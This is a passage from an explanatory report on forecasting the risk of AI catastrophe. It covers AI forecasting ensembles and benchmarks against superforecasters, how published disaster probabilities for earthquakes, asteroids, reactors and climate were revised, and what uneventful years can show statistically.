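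The institute could run the old and new ensembles side by side for a few weeks to separate the effect of changing models from the effect of news. Suppose that, in the week of a replacement, the old ensemble rises from 6% to 6.2% and the new one gives 6.95%. The 0.2-point rise is the old models' response to that week's news and research, and the other 0.75 points come from the change of models. When statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, they often join the old and new series where they overlap. With the same method, the institute would multiply the new ensemble's later readings by 6.2/6.95, or about 0.89, so a reading of 7.5% would become 6.7%.

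The joined series would show changes more clearly, but it would be a poor guide to the level of risk. If the new model is a better forecaster, its higher probability is useful information that the adjustment removes. Publishing both the joined and unadjusted series would avoid having to choose between them.

The institute could also keep one set of models unchanged for a year, but models become less accurate as their training data ages. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years for this reason. Web search reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

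Having the new model forecast earlier weeks, to get a continuous series from a single forecaster, may not work because its training data may include what happened in those weeks. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that telling models to disregard a known outcome works badly. For now, the simplest safeguard is to check the individual forecasts, which the institute already publishes. If the headline estimate rises while the forecasts from the three remaining models stay the same, the new model caused the rise.

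### Forecasts that assume faster progress

The institute also uses AIRO to study how the danger depends on AI capabilities. Each model forecasts the highest score any AI system will have on the Epoch index in six months. It then forecasts catastrophes again, assuming the score is higher or lower than its median forecast. On 10 September, the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176.

Each model's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose when it assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, a score it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Across the ensemble, the increase was a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

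This is a fairly large response to six months of slightly surprising progress. LEAP's experts roughly tripled their estimate for 2030 under rapid progress, but that scenario assumes a far larger advance. Each of the four models used its own 75th percentile as the assumed score, so the scores were not all the same. The factor therefore measures the models' response to a surprise of a given size, not the effect of reaching a particular level of capability.

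As with LEAP's scenarios, a model's conditional forecasts should average to its unconditional one. The two conditional forecasts here get equal weight because a score above the model's median should be as likely as one below it. A model that gives 0.47% overall and 0.60% after an above-median score should give 0.34% after a below-median score. If both conditional forecasts are above 0.47%, the model has misinterpreted the question.

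Such misunderstandings have happened. Astral Codex Ten reports that, in conversations in November 2026, the institute's staff described a test from about a year earlier in which AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new benchmark to measure the difference. Until its results are available, the factor of 1.42 deserves less trust than the headline forecasts.

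Like LEAP's scenario forecasts, AIRO's conditional forecasts don't isolate the harm that higher capabilities cause. An AI model could address this by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel, but a model could forecast them all at a higher running cost.

Checking the results is harder because researchers can't rerun history with one decision changed. The institute is therefore testing models on *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to observe the causal effect that the model was supposed to predict. The game is much simpler than the world, but these tests may show whether a model can distinguish a causal question from a conditional one.

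The forecast of 176 may be too low. Astral Codex Ten observes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, although some experts deny that this is a special problem. In the summer of 2026, for example, these forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. If the models are underestimating progress again, their conditional forecasts imply that the headline risk estimate is too low. This part of AIRO can soon be tested, because the index score for March 2027 will be public.

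### Have AI models caught up with superforecasters?

The institute's main evidence that AIRO can be trusted is ForecastBench, its test of how accurately AI systems predict real events. Epoch AI says the test uses market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as stock prices. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess earns 50.

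In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). If the trend continued in a straight line, AI would catch up in November 2026.

AI systems apparently matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The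 p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that two forecasters are equally good, especially when the sample is small.

The models in AIRO are general-purpose and have simpler tools than the specialised systems that match top human forecasters. Cassi's specialised system generates smaller questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, and another model then reviews their reasoning. Astral Codex Ten puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026. The institute claims only that the best models "approach" superforecaster accuracy, which seems about right.

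Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the human forecasts used in the comparison. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters in the comparison made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to revise them. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and teams have consistently beaten individuals in experiments. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the old human forecasts becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment doubts that a new round will help much if the superforecasters work the same way as before.

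In four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots each time, although one of the four differences was not statistically significant. As of May 2026, the professionals still led Metaculus's ranking of individual models. Based on a straight-line extrapolation, simple bots would overtake them around June 2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Someone who enters many bots has more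 chances to win by luck. Still, there is now strong evidence that the best systems are at least close to skilled humans on short-term questions.

### From next month to 2050

It is unclear how far this applies to forecasts of a catastrophe in 2050. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark's resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Many are also nearly settled when the models answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on resolved market questions and found that half of the questions had a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

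Limiting the probabilities a bot can give may help it in tournaments but could be harmful on AIRO. Metaculus found that 38% of the winning bot makers in its autumn 2025 tournament set a minimum and maximum for their bots' probabilities, and that those who did tended to score better than the other winners. The limits protect a bot from occasional overconfident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, a minimum of 1% worsens the bot's Brier score by at most 0.0001 compared with a forecast of 0%. But a bot with that minimum could never give AIRO's forecast of 0.01% for the coming year, and would overstate it a hundredfold. A good tournament record is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 1%.

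AI forecasters are also strongest where records exist. Telling the Future argues that their main advantage is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis, where a human would have to take shortcuts. A model can collect evidence about cyberattacks or laboratory safety faster than any human, but it then has to judge how that evidence affects the probability of an AI catastrophe, which has never happened.

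Alexander's question about respiratory infections shows how little anyone can check in forecasts this far ahead. FutureSearch gave 7%, a second AI system, from Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, since a badly flawed model might have given 60%, but no one will know until 2040 whether any of these estimates is accurate.

The institute makes modest claims for AIRO, calling the ForecastBench result "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may be state of the art and presenting automated forecasts as a supplement to human ones. It also argues that market questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events, which would make them more relevant to catastrophe. Good Judgment replies that the institute's examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on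 record. These questions are novel only in a weak sense, because a forecaster can start from past goals or temperatures.

### Copied answers and shared mistakes

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A model could therefore do well on these questions by copying human traders' estimates.

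Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed market price unchanged would earn about 70.9 points out of 100. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market.

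These results don't apply directly to AIRO, because the institute's baseline models could not search the news. There is also evidence that some AI systems do more than copy. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, gained 6% between June and September 2026 by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from market prices. Copying those prices could not have produced the profit, although a few months of gains could be luck.

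AIRO's models have no market price for a catastrophe in 2050, but they can find other estimates through web search, such as LEAP's 2% or Dario Amodei's 25% chance of human extinction. AIRO's 6% matches neither figure but could still depend on both, since combining them using the geometric mean of odds gives 7.6%. The models may also find last week's AIRO forecast and stay close to it, which would make the weekly series look more stable than the models' own assessment of the evidence.

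Readers can look for signs of copied estimates in the key sources each model lists, though a model may reproduce a published estimate from its training data without citing anything. A better test would be to block all pages containing such estimates and run the same models again. If the forecasts barely changed, copying through search would be a minor concern.

The models could also share mistakes without copying anybody. All four launch models came from two companies, and they probably learned from much of the same text. Suppose each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of n models is

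σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the typical error to half that of a single model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, an invented but plausible value, averaging cuts it by only 8%. AIRO uses a median, so the exact numbers differ, but the reasoning is similar. The wide range of estimates, from 1.5% to 7.5%, shows that the models don't all assess the risk the same way, but a shared bias could still make all four estimates too high or too low.

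Designers of forecasting bots try to avoid this by combining models that make different mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experimental ensemble from the British company Mantic that combines models from Google, OpenAI and xAI with a specially trained version of an open model. The institute could allow only one model per company. At launch, this would have replaced two of the four models with ones that scored lower on the Epoch index. In Metaculus's early tournaments, the choice of underlying model mattered more than anything else a bot maker did, so the loss of accuracy might have outweighed the gain in independence.

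## How are disaster probabilities revised where long records exist?

Between 2003 and 2014, seismologists raised the chance of a major earthquake near San Francisco within 30 years from 62% to 72%, although none had happened in the meantime. They published the model behind each figure, so a reader can trace much of the change to particular measurements and assumptions. The panels that estimate the risk from AI publish medians and written reasons, which make their revisions much harder to trace. Earthquakes, asteroids, nuclear reactors and the climate all have longer records than AI, but the published figures in all four fields still depend partly on expert judgement.

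### Earthquakes near San Francisco

The US Geological Survey (USGS) and its partners estimate the probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region over the next 30 years. USGS says about 100 scientists belonged to the working group that produced the 2003 estimate. The first three figures below come from the USGS publications *Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region*, *2008 Bay Area Earthquake Probabilities* (2008) and *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016).

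| Estimate | Probability over 30 years | Main changes since the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 62% | New data, new methods |
| 2008 | 63% | One model for the whole of California |
| 2014 | 72% | Better fault maps, ruptures that cross several faults, one reassuring model dropped |
| 2026 | 74.1% | Twelve more years without a major earthquake |

The historical record is thinner than these figures suggest. USGS's *Overview of Models and Methodology* lists six earthquakes of at least magnitude 6.5 in the region, in 1836, 1838, 1865, 1868, 1906 and 1989. Six in the 167 years to 2003 is a rate of 0.036 a year. If earthquakes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

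1 − e^(−0.036 × 30) ≈ 66%

This is close to the official 62%, even though the magnitude threshold is slightly lower. But six events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.013 to 0.078 events a year, which implies a probability between 33% and 90% over 30 years.

Geologists narrow this down with evidence from the faults. If the two sides of a fault move past each other by 20 millimetres a year, and a large earthquake releases four metres of that movement at once, such earthquakes must come about every 200 years on average. Buried soil layers can also show when a fault broke before written records began. On the southern Hayward Fault, the last five large earthquakes came about 140 years apart on average, and USGS pointed out that by 2008, 140 years had passed since the latest one.

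Field, Biasi and colleagues describe the 2014 model in *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*. The model assumes that a large earthquake relieves the stress on a fault, so the probability of another drops and then builds up again. They acknowledge that limited data have prevented scientists from definitively confirming this for large earthquakes. Where the scientists were unsure of an assumption, they kept several versions and used expert judgement to give each a weight. The combinations make 5,760 different forecasts.

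### New data or a new model?

A 2026 calculation helps to separate the effect of elapsed time from the effect of changes to the model. Quarnstrom's *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (2026) reports that the *San Francisco Chronicle* asked the USGS to update its decade-old estimates. According to Новини Планети's *Землетрус у Каліфорнії*, a news item that relays the *Daily Mail*, the scientists used the 2014 model and moved its starting point to 2026. World Journal's *灣區未來30年大地震機率74.1%* calls it a new model, but the only changes it describes are the added years and stress on the faults.

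Twelve quiet years raised the probability by about two percentage points. At that rate, the six years from 2008 to 2014 would account for about one point of the estimate's nine-point rise over that period. The other eight points came from better data and different modelling.

Much of the increase seems to come from the Calaveras Fault. Its estimated chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake was 7% in 2008, and Field and colleagues report that the 2014 model roughly tripled it. If faults broke independently, an increase from 7% to 21% would by itself raise the regional probability from 63% to about 69%.

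They attribute this change mostly to new estimates of how fast the faults slip and to new assumptions about where a rupture can stop. In the older model, ruptures generally ended at fixed boundaries between segments, and some faults could not produce a magnitude 6.7 earthquake. The older model allowed six sizes of rupture through one section of the San Andreas Fault, while the 2014 model allows more than 49,000. The number of faults covered also grew, from 16 in the first forecast in 1988 to about 350 in the 2014 forecast, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

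The scientists also dropped a model that had lowered the estimate. Large earthquakes have been rarer around San Francisco since the great 1906 earthquake than in the 55 years before it. *An empirical model for earthquake probabilities in the San Francisco Bay region* used the lower rate directly, because no theory of stress in the crust fully explained why it had lasted so long. The 2008 forecast gave this approach a weight of 30%, although its creators had no preferred physical explanation for the lower rate. By 2014 a more careful analysis had found significant reductions in the rate in only three small areas, one of them around San Francisco, and almost no one in the group supported keeping the model.

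As a rough illustration of the effect of such a decision, suppose the rest of the model gives a probability of 72% and a version with half as many earthquakes gives 47%. Including that version with a weight of 30% lowers the combined probability to 64.5%. The real effect may have been smaller, and it overlaps with the change on the Calaveras Fault, so the two can't simply be added. Still, a change in what the experts found plausible could have moved the headline probability by several points without any new earthquake.

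The record did constrain other estimates. The older model had produced more earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7 than California had experienced. The Southern California Earthquake Center's *Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)* explains that the 2014 model brought the rate of moderate earthquakes closer to the observed one. The expected interval between earthquakes of magnitude 6.7 or more lengthened from 4.8 to 6.3 years statewide, although the Bay Area's probability rose. Field (2015), in *UCERF3*, notes that the largest earthquakes became more likely because the model now lets several faults break together.

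A forecast of AI catastrophe by a fixed date should fall after an uneventful year, whereas the earthquake forecasts always cover the next 30 years. The earthquake forecasts would stay the same if the yearly rate were constant, and they rise only because geologists believe that stress accumulates. Nobody has proposed a comparable reason why an uneventful year should, by itself, make an AI catastrophe more likely.

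It is too early to judge the 2003 forecast. Nearly 24 of its 30 years have passed without an earthquake of the required size. At the constant rate implied by the forecast's 62% probability, the chance of going that long without one was 47%.

### The asteroid that was going to miss

Asteroid forecasts depend much less on this kind of judgement. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide, in December 2024 and soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) reports that NASA's estimate rose from 1.2% to 2.3%, then 2.6%, and reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025. It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% on 20 February and 0.0050% by 23 February.

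The 3.1% impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The asteroid's path had not changed, but new measurements narrowed the range of possible orbits after a week of bright moonlight ended and observers could see the faint object again.

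While the impact probability was rising, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained why a rise was to be expected. As astronomers narrow down where an asteroid will be, Earth fills a larger fraction of the remaining region, as long as Earth is still inside it. Suppose the asteroid could cross anywhere along a strip 100 Earths wide, with every position equally likely. The chance of a hit is 1%. When new observations halve the strip, the chance rises to 2% if Earth is still in it and falls to zero if it isn't.

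In practice, positions near the centre of the region are more likely than those at its edges. If the distance from Earth to the centre is d, the uncertainty has standard deviation σ, and D is Earth's diameter of about 12,700 kilometres, the probability is roughly

P ≈ D / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−d²/(2σ²))

The table uses an invented distance of 100,000 kilometres and halves the uncertainty at each step.

| Uncertainty σ | Probability of impact |
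|---|---|
| 400,000 km | 1.2% |
| 200,000 km | 2.2% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
| 25,000 km | 0.007% |

The probability would rise and then collapse at any distance, but it peaks at 3.1% only if the distance is near 100,000 kilometres. For 2024 YR4, the centre of the region also shifted with each batch of observations, so the real calculation was more complicated.

A scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory said afterwards that he had known the risk "was likely to go away" (The Washington Times, 2025). The 3.1% estimate was consistent with that expectation. It would probably fall to zero, but the small chance that it would climb to 100% kept its expected value at 3.1%.

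Astronomers still decide how much to trust each telescope's measurements and which ones to discard. Choices like these may explain why ESA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 peaked at 2.8%, while NASA's reached 3.1% (CBS News, *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032*). The relative gap was wider as the estimates fell. On 21 February, ESA's estimate was 0.16% and NASA's, based on 391 observations, was 0.28% (The Watchers, *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s impact probablity drops to 0.16%*, 2025). Within days the agencies had reached the same conclusion, because both were calculating the same orbit.

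### Reactors before and after a meltdown

Nuclear engineers in the early 1970s were closer to the position of AI forecasters, since no large American power reactor had ever melted down. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, listed the faults that could start an accident and multiplied the frequency of each by the chance that the safety systems would then fail. It estimated about one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

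Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts can understate the risk when the failures share a cause. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and each fails once in every 100 attempts to start it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or the same maintenance mistake, they fail together about once in 1,000. Engineers had good records for single pumps and valves but far fewer for joint failures or for operators under stress, so they had to estimate those probabilities partly by judgement.

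At the Commission's request, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study and reported in September 1978 (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). They praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. Lewis said in a television interview (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Reactors*) that the reviewers were sure the study had "greatly understated the uncertainty" in its conclusions. The reviewers blamed scarce data, some doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause.

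In January 1979 the regulator accepted the review's findings, a step that publishers of risk estimates seldom take. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 1979) announced the decision, and the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the new policy to Congress. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Its staff could still use parts of the analysis where the data were adequate. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) instructed the staff to send the review and the policy statement to every known recipient of the original study.

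Ten weeks after the statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation reduced the emergency cooling. The 1975 study had listed small leaks and human error as major contributors to the danger, and Lewis's group had complained that the regulator was paying too little attention to that finding. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though its overall risk estimate was unreliable.

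Later experience has not settled whether the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years was right. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. If the estimate were correct, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be about 22%, so the accident is only weak evidence against the estimate. With one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 200,000 to one in 900 per reactor-year.

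Even with a record of real disasters, an analyst has to judge which ones to count. Nuclear power plants worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Leaving aside several smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, five power reactors have suffered meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the true rate were one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years and meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, and the chance of at least three is about 8%. The study also dealt with American reactors, whose design was very different from Chernobyl's.

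### Forty years of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the average surface temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Scientists estimate this quantity as a range. The upper end matters most for disaster planning, much as a small probability of catastrophe does.

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The committee had very little evidence. Richard Kerr's *Three Degrees of Consensus* (2004) reports the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe's recollection that his own model gave about 2°C and James Hansen's gave about 4°C. Charney then allowed half a degree of error on either side. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) kept the same range in its first three assessments, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, and returned it to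 1.5°C in 2013.

The range lasted partly because of how feedbacks work. Without them, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2°C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and the warming also changes clouds and melts ice. If these feedbacks together return a fraction f of the warming as further warming, the total is

ΔT = 1.2 / (1 − f)

A feedback of 0.6 gives a climate sensitivity of 3°C. Raising the feedback to 0.73 gives about 4.5°C, but it has to fall to 0.2 to give 1.5°C. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal about feedbacks and still be unable to rule out high sensitivity. Clouds were the hardest feedback to estimate, because they reflect sunlight and also trap heat, and many of the processes that form them are too small for a global model to represent directly.

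Measurements of actual warming were of limited help in estimating climate sensitivity, because pollution particles reflect sunlight and have hidden an uncertain amount of the warming, and the oceans are still absorbing heat. The warming so far could reflect low sensitivity, or high sensitivity with much of the effect masked by particles. The IPCC reduced its lower bound in 2013 because several new studies of recent warming had produced low estimates. Researchers later found that those studies had probably underestimated long-run sensitivity, because the regions that had warmed least so far included some where warming would have the strongest feedbacks.

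Scientists could also have become considerably more confident in the range even though its limits stayed the same. Charney's committee attached no defined probability to those limits, whereas by 2013 the IPCC was using "likely" to mean at least a two-in-three chance.

In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, by combining studies of individual feedbacks with evidence from the warming since the 19th century and from the climates of the distant past, including the last ice age. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues had done much of the groundwork in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), which gave a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C.

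Suppose three kinds of evidence each make a climate sensitivity of 5°C a third as probable as one of 3°C. Any one of them alone leaves 5°C quite possible. If they are independent, together they make 5°C only 1/27 as probable as 3°C. If two of them share the same mistake, the fraction is closer to a ninth. Someone has to judge how independent they are, and the IPCC also decided not to take the very high sensitivities of several new climate models at face value. The range narrowed because of both better evidence and an agreed way of weighing it.

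### What a record adds

All four fields use expert judgement, so they differ from AI forecasting only in degree, but the difference is large. NASA's and ESA's peak estimates for the asteroid differed by about a tenth. Dropping one earthquake model changed the San Francisco figure by perhaps several points out of 72. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, the concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

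Repeated events help to limit disagreement. Anyone who claimed that the San Francisco region has a 1% chance of a major earthquake in 30 years would have to explain why it has had six since 1836. Sceptics and concerned forecasters can hold almost any view about the probability of AI catastrophe because there are no past cases they would have to explain.

Past events help estimate future risk only if the mechanism that produced them still operates. Gravity will act on an asteroid in 2032 as it does today, and the plates under California move much as they did in 1906. Reactors have changed more, because owners changed their equipment and training after each accident, so a reactor-year from 1975 is less informative about a plant running now. AI systems change faster than any of these, so the record of a model from 2023 is weak evidence about one that can carry out long tasks without supervision.

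Forecasters in these fields also find out whether their forecasts were right. In October 2008 astronomers spotted a small asteroid about 19 hours before it reached Earth and correctly predicted that it would come down over northern Sudan. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 old projections of global temperature with what followed. Ten were consistent with the observations, as were 14 after adjusting for differences between expected and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Modellers can use a failed projection to see which assumption to change.

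Climate sensitivity is the most similar of the four to AI catastrophe, since nobody can double the carbon dioxide in many atmospheres and count the results. But a well-tested theory of how heat enters and leaves the planet connects climate sensitivity to things that scientists can measure now. No theory as well tested connects today's measurements of AI systems to the chance that one of them kills a tenth of humanity.

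### What can be learned from years in which nothing happens

AI does have a record of sorts, which consists entirely of years without a catastrophe. Suppose the annual probability p is constant and each year is independent. The chance of n uneventful years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, a statistician looks for the value of p at which such a quiet spell would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

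For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Uneventful years | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Nearly four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI-caused catastrophe. That record alone rules out only annual probabilities above about 53%, and almost nobody has proposed one that high. The median forecast of LEAP's experts implies about 0.07% a year. Lowering the upper bound to that level would take roughly 4,300 years without a catastrophe.

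The bound is also easily misread as a 95% chance that the true probability is below 53%. That claim would require a starting belief about the probability, and with so short a record, the starting belief largely determines the answer. If a forecaster starts by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after four years without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the fifth is one in six. Another common starting belief, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 100%, puts the chance at one in ten. Most people would find both results absurdly high. A more sensible starting belief would fix this, but it has to come from somewhere other than the record.

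A likelihood ratio shows how slowly quiet years separate two reasonable views. If one person thinks the hazard rate is 1% a year and another thinks it is 0.1%, the chance of n uneventful years is e^(−0.01n) on the first view and e^(−0.001n) on the second. The ratio between them is

e^(0.009n)

After about 256 years without a catastrophe, this ratio reaches ten, which would turn even odds between the two views into ten to one for the lower rate. After four years, it is only 1.04. A single catastrophe would favour the higher rate by about ten to one, enough to cancel the evidence from those 256 years.

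Reactor operators gather evidence faster because they run many reactors at once. A hundred reactors provide 1,000 reactor-years in a decade, but there is only one humanity to observe. The 256-year figure also holds only if the rate is constant. If the danger comes mainly from systems more capable than today's, the years since ChatGPT's release did not test that danger, and the count would have to restart whenever the technology changed substantially.

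### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Historical records pose a further problem for estimating the risk of human extinction, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whatever the true risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this biases estimates of dangers that could have destroyed all observers.

If 1,000 inhabited planets had an extinction risk of 1% a year and another 1,000 had a risk of 0.1%, about 366 of the first group and 905 of the second would still have inhabitants after a century. Historians on all the surviving planets would find the same unbroken record of survival, so it might seem that they couldn't use it to work out which group they belong to.

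Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the supposed bias does not exist. The planets example shows why someone might agree. About 2.5 times as many survivors live in the safer group, which matches the ordinary likelihood ratio for 100 uneventful years, e^0.9. On this view, a historian who knows only that their planet has survived should treat its survival as evidence of safety, and the usual statistics need no correction. The two sides disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as something they have learned or as a precondition for learning anything.

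The dispute matters little in practice for natural dangers because the record is so long. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 67,000 a year for extinction from natural causes. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall judged the risk likely to be below one in 87,000 a year and considered whether observer selection could have biased their estimate. The bound does not apply to advanced AI, which was absent throughout that record.

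Selection effects matter less for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, because most people would survive it. The absence of such a disaster is therefore evidence about its probability. That evidence is weak almost entirely because the record covers few years and the technology has changed so much during them.

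## What can replace the record that AI lacks?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers have looked for evidence in forecasters' results on resolved questions, in the separate steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and in the smaller harms that AI has already caused. Any of these could in principle justify changing a published probability.

### What the 2022 forecasters got right and wrong

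Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate on the 38 of XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved questions concerned AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

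The two groups were less evenly matched on AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given in advance to the actual results on three tests of language models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
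| AI performs at gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each ratio measures how strongly the outcome favours the experts' expectations over the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four probably happened largely because AI models improved faster than expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

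Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there the experts were less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters may simply expect most technologies to develop slowly, which would explain why they were more accurate than experts on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

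Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would also forecast AI catastrophe perfectly every year until the first one. Success on such questions is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster has good reasons for a low estimate. The results do support publishing medians, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

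The institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their long-term risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So short-term accuracy in the tournament gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low figures for 2100 or the experts' higher ones.

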